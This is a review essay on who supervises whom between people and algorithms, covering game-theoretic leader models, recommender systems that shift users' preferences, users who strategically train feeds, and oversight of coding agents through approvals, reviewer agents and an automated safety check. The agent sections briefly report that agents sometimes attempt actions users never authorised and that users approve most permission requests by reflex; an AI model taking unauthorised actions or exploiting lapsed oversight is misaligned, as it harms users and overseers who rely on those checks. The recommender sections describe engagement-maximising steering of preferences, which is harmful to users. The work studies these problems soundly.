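A chatbot that has finished learning will use style 1 for both kinds of prompt, so the user should write short ones and earn 0.6. But suppose she tests both kinds while the chatbot is still trying both styles equally often. Short prompts then earn her an average of 0.4 and detailed ones 0.45. If she settles on detailed prompts for good, she will earn 0.5 once the chatbot has learned, and the chatbot will earn 0.3. Each earns 0.1 less per round than it could have, because she drew her conclusions too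 early. Donahue and colleagues propose that the leader wait until the follower has partly settled and ignore earlier results.

Patience is not always enough. Suppose the chatbot's reward for answering a short prompt is almost the same in both styles, while the user earns 0.6 from one and 0.2 from the other. The tiny difference in the chatbot's rewards then determines whether the user should write short prompts at all. With noisy feedback, detecting that difference may take many thousands of rounds. Donahue and colleagues prove that, whatever methods the two parties use, there are cases in which at least one party's average reward per round falls short of its Stackelberg reward by a constant amount.

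They therefore propose a more modest target that allows for small mistakes by the other party. With a leader who waits, both parties' total shortfall from this target grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, and no method can guarantee slower growth in general. The average shortfall per round shrinks slowly, becoming ten times smaller after a thousand times as many rounds. Learning can be faster if the two parties agree on which outcomes are substantially different, even if they disagree about which are better.

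### Users who commit in advance

A user can lead a recommender system by committing to a way of responding to it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead the user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises the time they spend.

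One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She also likes a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. The algorithm earns more from the singer, so it will keep playing those songs unless she refuses them often enough. Each time she refuses, she gives up a song she would enjoy and gets nothing in the meantime.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per step and the singer is worth 8. Suppose also that other listeners like the singer so much that only a complete refusal will change what the algorithm plays for her. If she accepts the singer, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and 10 at every step afterwards. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next step relative to the present one. Refusing is better when 10γ is greater than 8, so γ must exceed 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is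 roughly the number of steps she takes into account. In general, she will refuse only if

her horizon > b/(b − a),

where b is the value of the item she really wants and a is the value of the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be 20 steps. The closer a temptation comes to what she wants, the more foresight she needs to resist it.

A user who plans over too short a horizon accepts whatever content best serves the algorithm's objective. She is still formally the leader, because the algorithm responds to her strategy, but being the leader does not guarantee her any influence over the outcome.

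A signal that takes a little effort to send can help. Suppose the service adds a button that registers disinterest, that the effort of pressing it is worth 1 on the same scale, and that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. By Shirali's formula, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button lets her show the algorithm what she wants while still getting some enjoyment from the songs it plays in the meantime.

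This is pure theory, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. Shirali cites evidence from other researchers that some users do act strategically. The model is most useful for showing that the burden falls on the person who wants something different from most other users.

### Does leading amount to supervising?

Whether a viewer or her video feed leads depends on which choice is being modeled and over what period. In Donahue and colleagues' model, the feed leads because the list comes before the click. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the viewer leads, provided that the feed updates much faster than her habits change. She also leads in Shirali's model, because she commits to a strategy. These answers differ much as Rakova and Chowdhury's two drawings do, but here the models can all be right because they describe different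 choices. Today's list comes before today's click, and a habit of skipping gossip comes before the feed's algorithm is next retrained.

Like a supervisor, a leader learns from the results of its actions. Sheridan's supervisor also plans with an idea of how the machine will behave, and a leader likewise needs some model of the follower, though it can be very crude. The machine in Experiment 3 had only a comparison between two slopes, and a leader that learns by trial and error needs to know only which of its choices turned out well.

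Unlike a supervisor, a leader does not always need to monitor the other party. In the harder version of Donahue and colleagues' model, the leader observes only its own rewards and never sees what the follower does, yet most of their methods still work. A supervisor in that position would not be doing her job, because she could not tell whether a good result came from a machine working properly or from luck.

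The roles of leader and supervisor conflict over when to intervene. In the worked example, the machine commits to m = 3h and the person answers with h = 0.1. The machine could then reduce its cost from 0.025 to 0.005 by abandoning the rule and matching her. But if she expected it to do that, she would play 0.5, as she does when she leads, and its cost would be 0.125. The machine leads only because it cannot abandon its rule after she has chosen. A supervisor, by contrast, must be able to step in when something goes wrong, including when her own instructions turn out to be mistaken.

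A person can also have the power to stop a machine without leading it. Suppose she would lose 0.4 by walking away from the game, and the machine's owners would lose more from her departure than from anything else in the example. She would lose 0.45 under the rule m = 3h, so she would leave. The steepest rule she would accept is m = 2h, under which she loses exactly 0.4 and the machine loses 0.04. If leaving meant losing only 0.25, the steepest rule she would accept would be m = h, and the outcome for both would be the same as if she had led.

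## How far do recommender systems steer their users, and users their feeds?

Game theory can establish which side leads, but not how much either side influences the other in practice. This influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe a user's interests directly. Researchers have studied it using mathematical models, simulated users, past ratings and, more recently, experiments on people.

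### When interest runs to an extreme

Jiang and colleagues studied how a user's interest in an item changes if a system keeps showing it to her. They call the interest degenerate if it eventually moves further from its starting point than any fixed limit. The degeneracy is weak if the interest may come back each time, and strong if it heads towards plus or minus infinity and never returns.

In the simplest version, each showing changes her interest μ by a fixed rule:

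μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

Suppose her interest starts at 3. If k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, each showing moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, and after 20 showings it is about 1.24. If k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, each showing moves it away from 1 by a tenth of the gap, and after 20 it is about 14.5. In general, her interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if k is positive. The outcome depends on how she reacts to repetition, which the recommender does not control.

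Real reactions vary, so the general version adds chance. Weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold level of interest. Above it, the next showing always has some chance of raising the user's interest, and below it, the next showing always has some chance of lowering it. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change in interest exceed a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from zero in either direction, the average change move it further from zero by at least some fixed amount.

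In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a click raises the user's interest in an item and a non-click lowers it by the same amount. If that amount is 0.01, a user whose interest is 0.5 clicks 62% of the time, and her interest rises by an average of 0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.0024 per showing. At an interest of 3, she clicks 95% of the time and the average rise is 0.009, so her interest grows faster the more she already likes the item.

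Jiang and colleagues' strong condition holds only for items with positive steps, although they conclude that interest in every simulated item goes to an extreme. If the step is −0.01, a click lowers the user's interest. An interest of 3 then falls by 0.009 per showing on average, and an interest of −3 rises by the same amount, so both return towards zero. Such an item still meets the weak condition, because a long enough run of unlikely responses would push her interest past any limit. That could take far longer than a human lifetime, so weak degeneracy is not in itself a reason for alarm.

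The recommender affects how fast interests drift. In a simulation, Jiang and colleagues had five recommenders each show a user five items at a time from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that her clicks reinforced most. A recommender given her exact interests drove them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks, so better prediction can make the drift worse. Adding a little random error to the exact recommender sped up the drift, because it then showed items that shifted her interests in larger steps. Adding more error slowed the drift. The best remedies in the simulation were to keep some randomness in the choice of items and to add new items at a steady rate, so that the system never has to show any one item indefinitely.

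Jiang and colleagues treat each item as independent of the rest. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, object that recommenders usually work by finding items similar to ones the user already likes. In their model, the system recommends only the kinds of item that appear in a user's recent history. Suppose the history holds her last three videos, about cooking, chess and cooking. If the next two she watches are about cooking, chess drops out of the history and the system will never recommend it again. A user who watches only what the system recommends will eventually be left with one kind of video, which does not happen to a user who ignores the recommendations.

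This trap follows from the assumption that the system never tries anything new. By the same mathematics, a user who usually follows the recommendations can still escape the trap, because she can always bring another topic back into her history by occasionally finding a video for herself.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a company releases it. Their method starts with a service's records of the lists it showed and the items people chose. It assumes that the more a user values an item, the more likely she is to choose it. A neural network then learns to infer, from each user's history, the preferences that best predict her next choice.

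In a test of a new recommender, the recommender picks a list for a user and the network predicts her choice. Both are added to her history, and the process repeats. The average of many such runs is a forecast of how her preferences would change.

A forecast does not show whether the change would be bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining a bad change and instead name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust. One is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way preferences would change if the recommender chose items at random. They then compare two values for each item the user chooses:

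distance = value by her new preferences − value by the safe preferences.

Suppose a feed leads a user to watch celebrity gossip, and she now values a gossip video at 8. If she would have valued it at 3 after using a random feed, the distance for that video is 5. A large total distance over time is a reason to investigate the recommender.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The short-term recommender in the table maximised the user's next response. The long-term one used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many rounds. The penalised one also had to choose items that scored well by the two safe standards. Each figure is the total value of the items chosen, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

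| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but users would have found its items worthless by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company selling advertisements probably would not.

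In practice, a company would have to rely on the network's estimates because it could not see users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues used these estimates to train and score the recommenders, the penalised one still ranked higher. Its estimated combined score of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52, but the estimate for the recommender without a penalty was 7.17, more than double its true score of 3.36. Such an overestimate is worrying in a safety check because it makes the more harmful system look better than it is.

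The experiment shows that the method can work, but it provides no evidence about existing platforms, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately made simulated users with certain preferences more predictable, so that the recommender would gain by moving users towards those preferences. The random baseline is also questionable, since even random recommendations changed users' interests in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. If good recommendations helped a user discover that she loves jazz, she would count as having moved away from both safe standards. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that their method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

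### Barrier-to-exit

Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a simpler measure, barrier-to-exit, that needs only a record of ratings. It is a proxy for the effort a user must make before a recommender system registers a change in their preferences. They calculated it from public data from MovieLens, a film recommendation service run by researchers at the University of Minnesota.

The calculation begins with a score for the user's revealed preference in a category, such as horror, during one period:

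c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ,

where each r is her rating of a film and each m is the film's relevance to the category. If she gives five stars to a pure horror film (relevance 1) and five to a horror comedy (relevance 0.8), her horror score for the period is 5 + 4 = 9.

The next step sets two thresholds from her scores over recent periods:

upper threshold = mean + 2 standard deviations

lower threshold = mean − 2 standard deviations.

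Rakova and Chowdhury average these thresholds across all categories. An exit begins when her score in a category is above the upper threshold and ends when it falls below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of her scores during the exit. Rakova and Chowdhury include the scores at both ends, whereas Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, includes only those strictly between the thresholds. The following example uses Rystrøm's version and holds the thresholds fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

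| User | Scores by period | Thresholds | Barrier-to-exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 6, 5, 4, 1 | 8 and 2 | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 |
| Ben | 9, 5, 1 | 8 and 2 | 5 |
| Cleo | 18, 12, 10, 8, 2 | 16 and 4 | 12 + 10 + 8 = 30 |

Ana took three intermediate periods to leave the category and Ben took one, so it makes sense that her barrier is higher. Cleo left as quickly as Ana, but her barrier is twice as high because she rates twice as many films, which doubles her scores and thresholds. The measure therefore mixes the difficulty of leaving a category with how much a person uses the service.

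It also treats a bad rating as a sign of interest. Ten pure horror films rated one star each give a score of 10, the same as two rated five stars each, so a user who has come to hate horror and keeps rating it poorly can appear to like it.

The formula's most serious problem is that it leaves out the recommendations. MovieLens does not publish the lists it shows people, so Rakova and Chowdhury could not use them. Suppose that two users of different services give identical ratings. One user's service stops recommending horror after the first bad rating, while the other's continues for months. Both users have the same barrier-to-exit, although the second had to do far more to stop the horror recommendations.

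Rakova and Chowdhury acknowledge that a full measurement would require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They present the metric as one possible proxy and illustrate it with a single user's scores for 16 tags, such as "dystopia" and "time travel". They suggest that a system with a lower barrier would let its users change more easily, but they do not test this.

### Twenty years of Amazon ratings

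Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of what she calls surveillance capitalism, argues that companies that profit from predicting behaviour will eventually try to shape it. This argument led Rystrøm to apply barrier-to-exit to Amazon. If Amazon had made its customers more predictable in this way, they should have found it harder over time to change their preferences. Rystrøm tested this on a public collection of about 51 million book ratings that some 15 million users gave between 1998 and 2018.

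The final analysis covered 84,806 observations of barrier-to-exit from 51,208 users in 330 categories. It allowed for differences between users and between categories, and for the number of ratings each user gave during an exit. The barrier grew by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over twenty years (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43).

Growth this consistent in such a large sample is unlikely to be due to chance. But the increase is modest compared with the effect of activity. In Rystrøm's model, doubling the number of ratings a user gives during an exit is associated with a barrier about 53% higher, which is more than the whole increase over twenty years.

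The growth does not show that Amazon manipulated anyone, partly because very few customers qualified for the analysis. Rystrøm kept only those with more than 20 ratings whose scores moved from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, roughly one in 300 users in the collection. The measure omits the readers who found it hardest to change, because they never managed to leave a category, and those who found it easiest, because they left in a single jump and have no scores in between.

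Ratings are also a weak proxy for what Amazon's recommender learns about its customers. Rystrøm explains that the system probably relies mainly on what people browse and buy, and that people rate books partly to help other shoppers. A customer who stops buying thrillers may change her recommendations without rating anything. The data did not show how relevant each book was to each category, so Rystrøm estimated this from how often categories appeared together.

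Finally, this calculation also leaves out the recommendations. If readers' tastes had begun to change more gradually for reasons unrelated to Amazon, the barrier could have risen in the same way. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun", and mentions the alternative of an audit with fake accounts. Investigators would control what each account does and record what the system recommends in response, which ratings alone cannot show.

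### What could a user get the system to show?

Another approach examines the recommender's rule directly. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) defines an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it. Her recourse is the share of unseen items she can reach, and a library's availability is the share of its items that at least one user can reach. The method can also score how difficult each change to her ratings would be and find the easiest way to reach an item.

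A film can become unreachable without anyone intending it. Suppose a service describes each film by two numbers, one for action and one for comedy, and each user by how much she values action and comedy, with neither value below zero. To predict her rating of a film, it multiplies the film's action number by her value for action, does the same for comedy, and adds the results.

| Film | Action | Comedy | Prediction for a user who values both at 1 | Prediction for a user who values action at 2 and comedy at 1 |
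|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

No combination of tastes makes film C the top prediction. The system predicts that many people would quite like C, but that they would all like something else more. If the service shows only its top prediction, a user who has yet to see A and B will never receive C, whatever ratings they give.

Services use many more than two numbers per film, which gives each film more ways to rank first for some user. Dean and colleagues audited models trained on about 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had rated fewer than 100 films, at least about 60% of the films were available with 16 numbers per film, and at least about 99% with 256 or 512. The films not found to be available tended to have fewer and lower ratings. If the system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings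 and may remain unavailable.

More numbers per film also make the system harder for an individual to control. If every film is available, a user can be sure of reaching all of them when she can change at least as many sufficiently different ratings as there are numbers per film, which is 16 in the smallest model and 512 in the largest. When Dean and colleagues let users rate only five new films, the smaller models therefore gave them more recourse. Users also had slightly more recourse when the five films were chosen at random than when they were the five the system predicted they would like best, so showing users only the top predictions can limit their influence on later recommendations.

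Unlike barrier-to-exit, reachability includes the system's response. It also distinguishes a film that is unlikely to appear from one that cannot appear. But calculating it exactly requires access to the model, and Dean and colleagues worked it out for one round of recommendations from a fairly simple class of models. Reachability also doesn't measure steering, since a feed could leave every film reachable and still push most of its users towards the same few.

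### What people see, do and believe

A feed's effects on what people see, choose and believe each need separate evidence, because a feed can change what people see without changing their choices, or change their choices without changing their beliefs.

Feeds choose which items to show, so they clearly affect what people see. Dean and colleagues cite a figure that more than 70% of YouTube views come from recommended videos. Some people would have searched for the same videos anyway, so recommendations did not cause all of those views.

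It is less clear that feeds narrow what people see. In a 2014 study of MovieLens, Nguyen and colleagues found that the films shown to users became slightly less diverse over time, but the decline was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. Rakova and Chowdhury object that the comparison left out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Neither result establishes cause, since people who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't.

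Experiments can deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to different feeds. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of YouTube. They manipulated the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which show people a narrow selection matched to their views, and "rabbit holes", which lead people step by step towards more extreme material. Liu and colleagues report that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes, although many writers blame filter bubbles and rabbit holes for political polarisation.

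This is good evidence that a partisan feed does not quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where some of the team work.

In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, showing a user an item ten times could change her interest in it by at most 0.1, which would raise her chance of clicking from 50% to 52.5%. A short experiment could easily miss so small a change, even though in the model her interest may eventually become extreme. This is no reason to believe that real interests drift, but it does mean the result of Liu and colleagues cannot rule out a slow drift.

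Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered posts in the real feeds of people who use X (formerly Twitter) to study affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other political side rather than disagreement about policy. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, a researcher who had studied echo chambers said the results help to reconcile earlier experiments. On this reading, changing the mix of political opinions in a feed often does little, while changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect.

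The same researcher advised caution because the experiment measured only short-term effects and took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The interpretation is still plausible, since a hostile post may make a reader angrier at her opponents without giving her any reason to change her mind about taxes. A survey with questions only about policy would then not detect the feed's main effect.

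Both experiments concern politics, but the theories of drift apply to interests of any kind. To test those theories, researchers would have to assign people to different recommenders for many months and regularly ask them, outside the feed, what they like, since clicks depend partly on what the feed offers.

### Users who train their feeds

Most recommenders are designed as if a user's response to an item depends only on the item. They treat a "like" as a sign that the listener enjoys the song, whichever algorithm chose it. But a listener who knows that the system learns from her responses may use them to influence later recommendations. She might ignore a guilty pleasure because she does not want a week of similar songs, or "like" a boring song to support the singer.

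Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them later. They recruited 750 people to use a custom music player for two five-minute sessions each, and analysed the results of 657. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from what the participants had been told.

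The instructions led half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, while the others were told that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no information about how it worked.

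Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, while those who thought that listening time mattered most rated 6.4. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment in the session to give the algorithm more information.

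The results are hard to explain solely by participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues point out that people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although their instructions mentioned neither. Those who expected recommendations also made more use of other buttons on the player, such as "pause" and "back", which no instructions had mentioned.

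One result fits Cen and colleagues' account less well. If people adapt to an algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expect recommendations should respond more strongly to information about how it works, but the experiment found no strong evidence that they did. People who expected nothing in return also adjusted their behaviour to what the algorithm was said to track. They may have been following habits formed on services such as Spotify, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or trying to help. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm than that they always do so for their own benefit.

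People over 35 responded to the instructions about as much as younger people, but in different ways. When they expected recommendations, the younger group skipped more songs quickly, while the older group relied more on likes, dislikes and the player's other buttons. Frequent users of music services rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, while infrequent users rated only 1.5 more, perhaps because they had less to gain.

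In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on the services they normally use. Some browsed in private mode, kept separate accounts for different moods, or ignored things they liked so that the system would not classify them too narrowly. These users are trying to lead, in the game-theoretic sense, and they come closer to Sheridan's idea of teaching a machine than viewers whose clicks train the system only as a side effect.

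But the experiment cannot show whether the participants' tactics would have worked, because nothing they did could change the songs in either session. A listener with a mistaken idea of the algorithm might make her recommendations worse. To measure how much listeners influence their recommendations, researchers would need to vary the listeners' behaviour and observe how a real recommender responds.

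Strategic behaviour also makes a recommender's influence on its users harder to measure. Suppose a listener skips songs she enjoys because she fears that the service will play too many like them. After the service changes its algorithm, she stops worrying and plays those songs to the end. Carroll and colleagues' method would probably infer, incorrectly, that the new algorithm had given her a taste for them.

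## Who supervises whom when the algorithm is a chatbot or an AI agent?

A recommender system has to infer from people's clicks what they want. A chatbot or an AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so people can state a goal, explain it and correct misunderstandings. That ought to make them stronger supervisors. But they can hand an agent far more work than they have time to watch, and they also ask chatbots what they should do or want.

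### Seven stages of supervising a coding agent

Software developers were among the first to delegate long tasks to agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers who had at least three years' experience and regularly used coding agents. Each brought a task from a real project, such as fixing bugs in a trading system, and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Afterwards, the developers drew diagrams of how they supervise, dividing the work into stages and marking repeated steps.

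From the diagrams and the sessions, Park and colleagues rearranged Sheridan's five functions into seven stages.

| Sheridan's function | Stage with a coding agent | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, and the first round of teaching | Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and the signs of success, which the agent takes as its instructions |
| Monitor | Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and watches its changes as it works |
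| Monitor | Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Monitor | Review | Tests and reads the finished work |
| Intervene, then teach again | Teach | Tells the agent what to correct |
| Intervene | Manual fix | Corrects the code herself |
| Learn | Update assets | Records lessons in files that will guide the agent next time |

Planning and teaching merge because the agent can read a plan, whereas the operator of the undersea arm had to translate her plan into positions and force limits. A developer writes the plan in enough detail for the agent to act on it, and for one participant "the planning itself was the teaching". The developer may revise the plan several times before any work starts, often with suggestions from the agent.

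This saves a step but creates a new kind of error. Unlike the arm, an agent fills gaps in a plan by guessing, and one participant reported seeing these guesses only when examining the result. That is one reason review became a separate stage, whereas Sheridan treated it as part of monitoring.

Supervision departs most from the classical picture while people wait for an agent to finish. Some participants used the time to plan a task for another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Turning away is more reasonable when the agent is writing code than when it is operating a valve on the seabed, because a developer can usually test a program before anyone relies on it.

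If the developer finds a problem during the review, she either instructs the agent again, monitors it or waits, and reviews the new result, or she fixes the code by hand and reviews it again. Afterwards she may record what she has learned. One developer, for example, keeps a file of the agent's past mistakes and has a rule that the agent must add to it. Sheridan's supervisor learned mainly by improving her own understanding, whereas here some of what is learned is stored in a file, which helps the agent even if the developer forgets it.

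Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before asking them to draw their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose. The sessions were also short. The team's framework describes what developers do, but the study did not test whether it works.

The team then used the seven stages to analyse 102 discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 were about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what people choose to write about, not how they spend their time, but they are consistent with developers working hardest before and after the agent runs.

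### Handing supervision to other agents

Many of the developers on Reddit had given part of the supervision to other agents. In a common arrangement, one agent writes the code and a second reviews it and sends back any problems, until it finds no more. Other agents check whether any agent has become stuck. Developers also use hooks, small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, such as a test after every edit. An agent may miss a written instruction when it has a lot of other text to process, but a hook runs every time.

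The developer still supervises, but indirectly, by deciding in advance what the other agents will check, what should happen when they find a fault, and when the cycle should stop. If she gets these decisions wrong, the agents can go through many rounds of correction without anyone noticing.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a program contains 100 errors and the first reviewing agent misses 20. A second agent that misses a fifth of those leaves four, but one that tends to miss the same errors as the first might miss half of them and leave ten. Some developers therefore choose reviewers from different companies, or ask one agent to look only for security problems and another only for missing tests.

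Adding reviewers does not fix an incomplete plan. A reviewing agent can compare the code with what the developer wrote in the plan, but not with what she meant and left out, so two agents may agree that the work is finished even though it isn't what she wanted. Checking the code against the plan is therefore easier to delegate than checking it against her intention, which she may recognise only when she sees the result.

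Delegating review to other agents also changes which errors reach the developer. One developer values having them remove the obvious mistakes before human review. But people tend to monitor less closely when errors are rare, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch, both because they are less obvious and because the developer no longer expects them. Some developers deliberately do part of the work themselves. One periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent to maintain a mental picture of the system, as Bainbridge might have advised. Park and colleagues did not measure whether any of these arrangements produced better software.

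### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision varies with users' experience. When Anthropic collected the data, its programming agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

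Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from a machine that acts only with a person's approval to one that acts unless a person stops it.

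The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures less generously, concluding that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so there is little to interrupt. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

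Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In about 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop about three turns in 100 to inform or correct the agent.

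The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, is to offer a choice between approaches; in 11% it asks for approval. This transfers some of the monitoring to the agent, which decides when the person needs to look. It helps only with problems the agent detects, so the person gets no warning of a mistake the agent makes with confidence.

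Anthropic gives other possible explanations for the trends. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering a setting that was off when they started. There may also be a selection effect, because people who dislike or distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

### Neglect or supervision by exception?

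Supervising by exception means letting routine work pass and stepping in only when something unusual happens. Managers commonly work this way, and it can be a sensible use of limited attention. But a person who has stopped paying attention also lets routine work pass, so counting approvals does not reveal whether someone is still supervising.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and two users each reject 30. One user examines the actions, and the other chooses which to reject at random.

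| | Dangerous actions rejected, of 10 | Harmless actions rejected, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who examines the actions | 9 | 21 | 97% |
| User who rejects at random (average) | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97% |

Users accept 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To interpret that figure, we need to know which actions should have been stopped.

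Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous permission request during a coding exercise, in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run if they had approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Such lapses matter because agents sometimes attempt actions that their users have not authorised.

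The result is good evidence that approving individual commands often becomes a reflex. The exact rate may not apply to ordinary users, who have their own projects to protect. They also have more time to form habits. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions and put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. The decline over a session resembles the findings on vigilance. But testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far.

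Users do resist Claude Code's plans, rejecting them 39% of the time. This rate is not directly comparable to the rate for routine commands, because a plan contains far more to disagree with and sending it back is a normal way to revise it. Both rates are consistent with Park and colleagues' account, in which developers put their effort into the plan and the finished work, so a developer may neglect the permission requests and still supervise the project.

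The test cannot show how well people supervise after switching off the requests. It suggests that they lose little oversight by doing so, since the testers caught only about one dangerous command in seven. But people may not catch any more by watching the agent or reviewing its work later.

To distinguish supervision by exception from neglect, researchers could plant faults in the work of agents that run without approval and record whether users interrupt, find the fault in review or miss it. They could also compare how often users interrupt faulty and sound turns. A large difference would indicate supervision by exception, and no difference would indicate neglect. It would also help to log whether users opened the changed files before accepting them, and to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty. Assigning the approval setting at random would separate its effect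 from the effect of experience.

Anthropic instead moved the approvals to an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the others. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. The user therefore does supervise by exception, but the software determines what counts as an exception. In the test with planted commands, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so also requiring a person's approval would have stopped about 5% of what the check missed.

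All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and outsiders cannot inspect the sessions. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions, and the company reported the planted-command test while announcing the change that the test supported. The company also published several caveats and some unflattering details, but its commercial interest in fewer interruptions is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the test.

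### When the supervisor's judgement moves

A supervisor objects when her judgement differs from the machine's. If working with the machine moves her judgement closer to the machine's, she will object less, even when she is paying full attention. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether this happens.

In Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these judgements chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

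The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53% of answers are "sad" regardless of the faces shown, a program that says "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50% of them, while one that always says "sad" will match 53%. A program that tries to predict such answers therefore does best by always giving the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with this bias, it called every group of faces sad, but when they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, its bias stayed at 3%.

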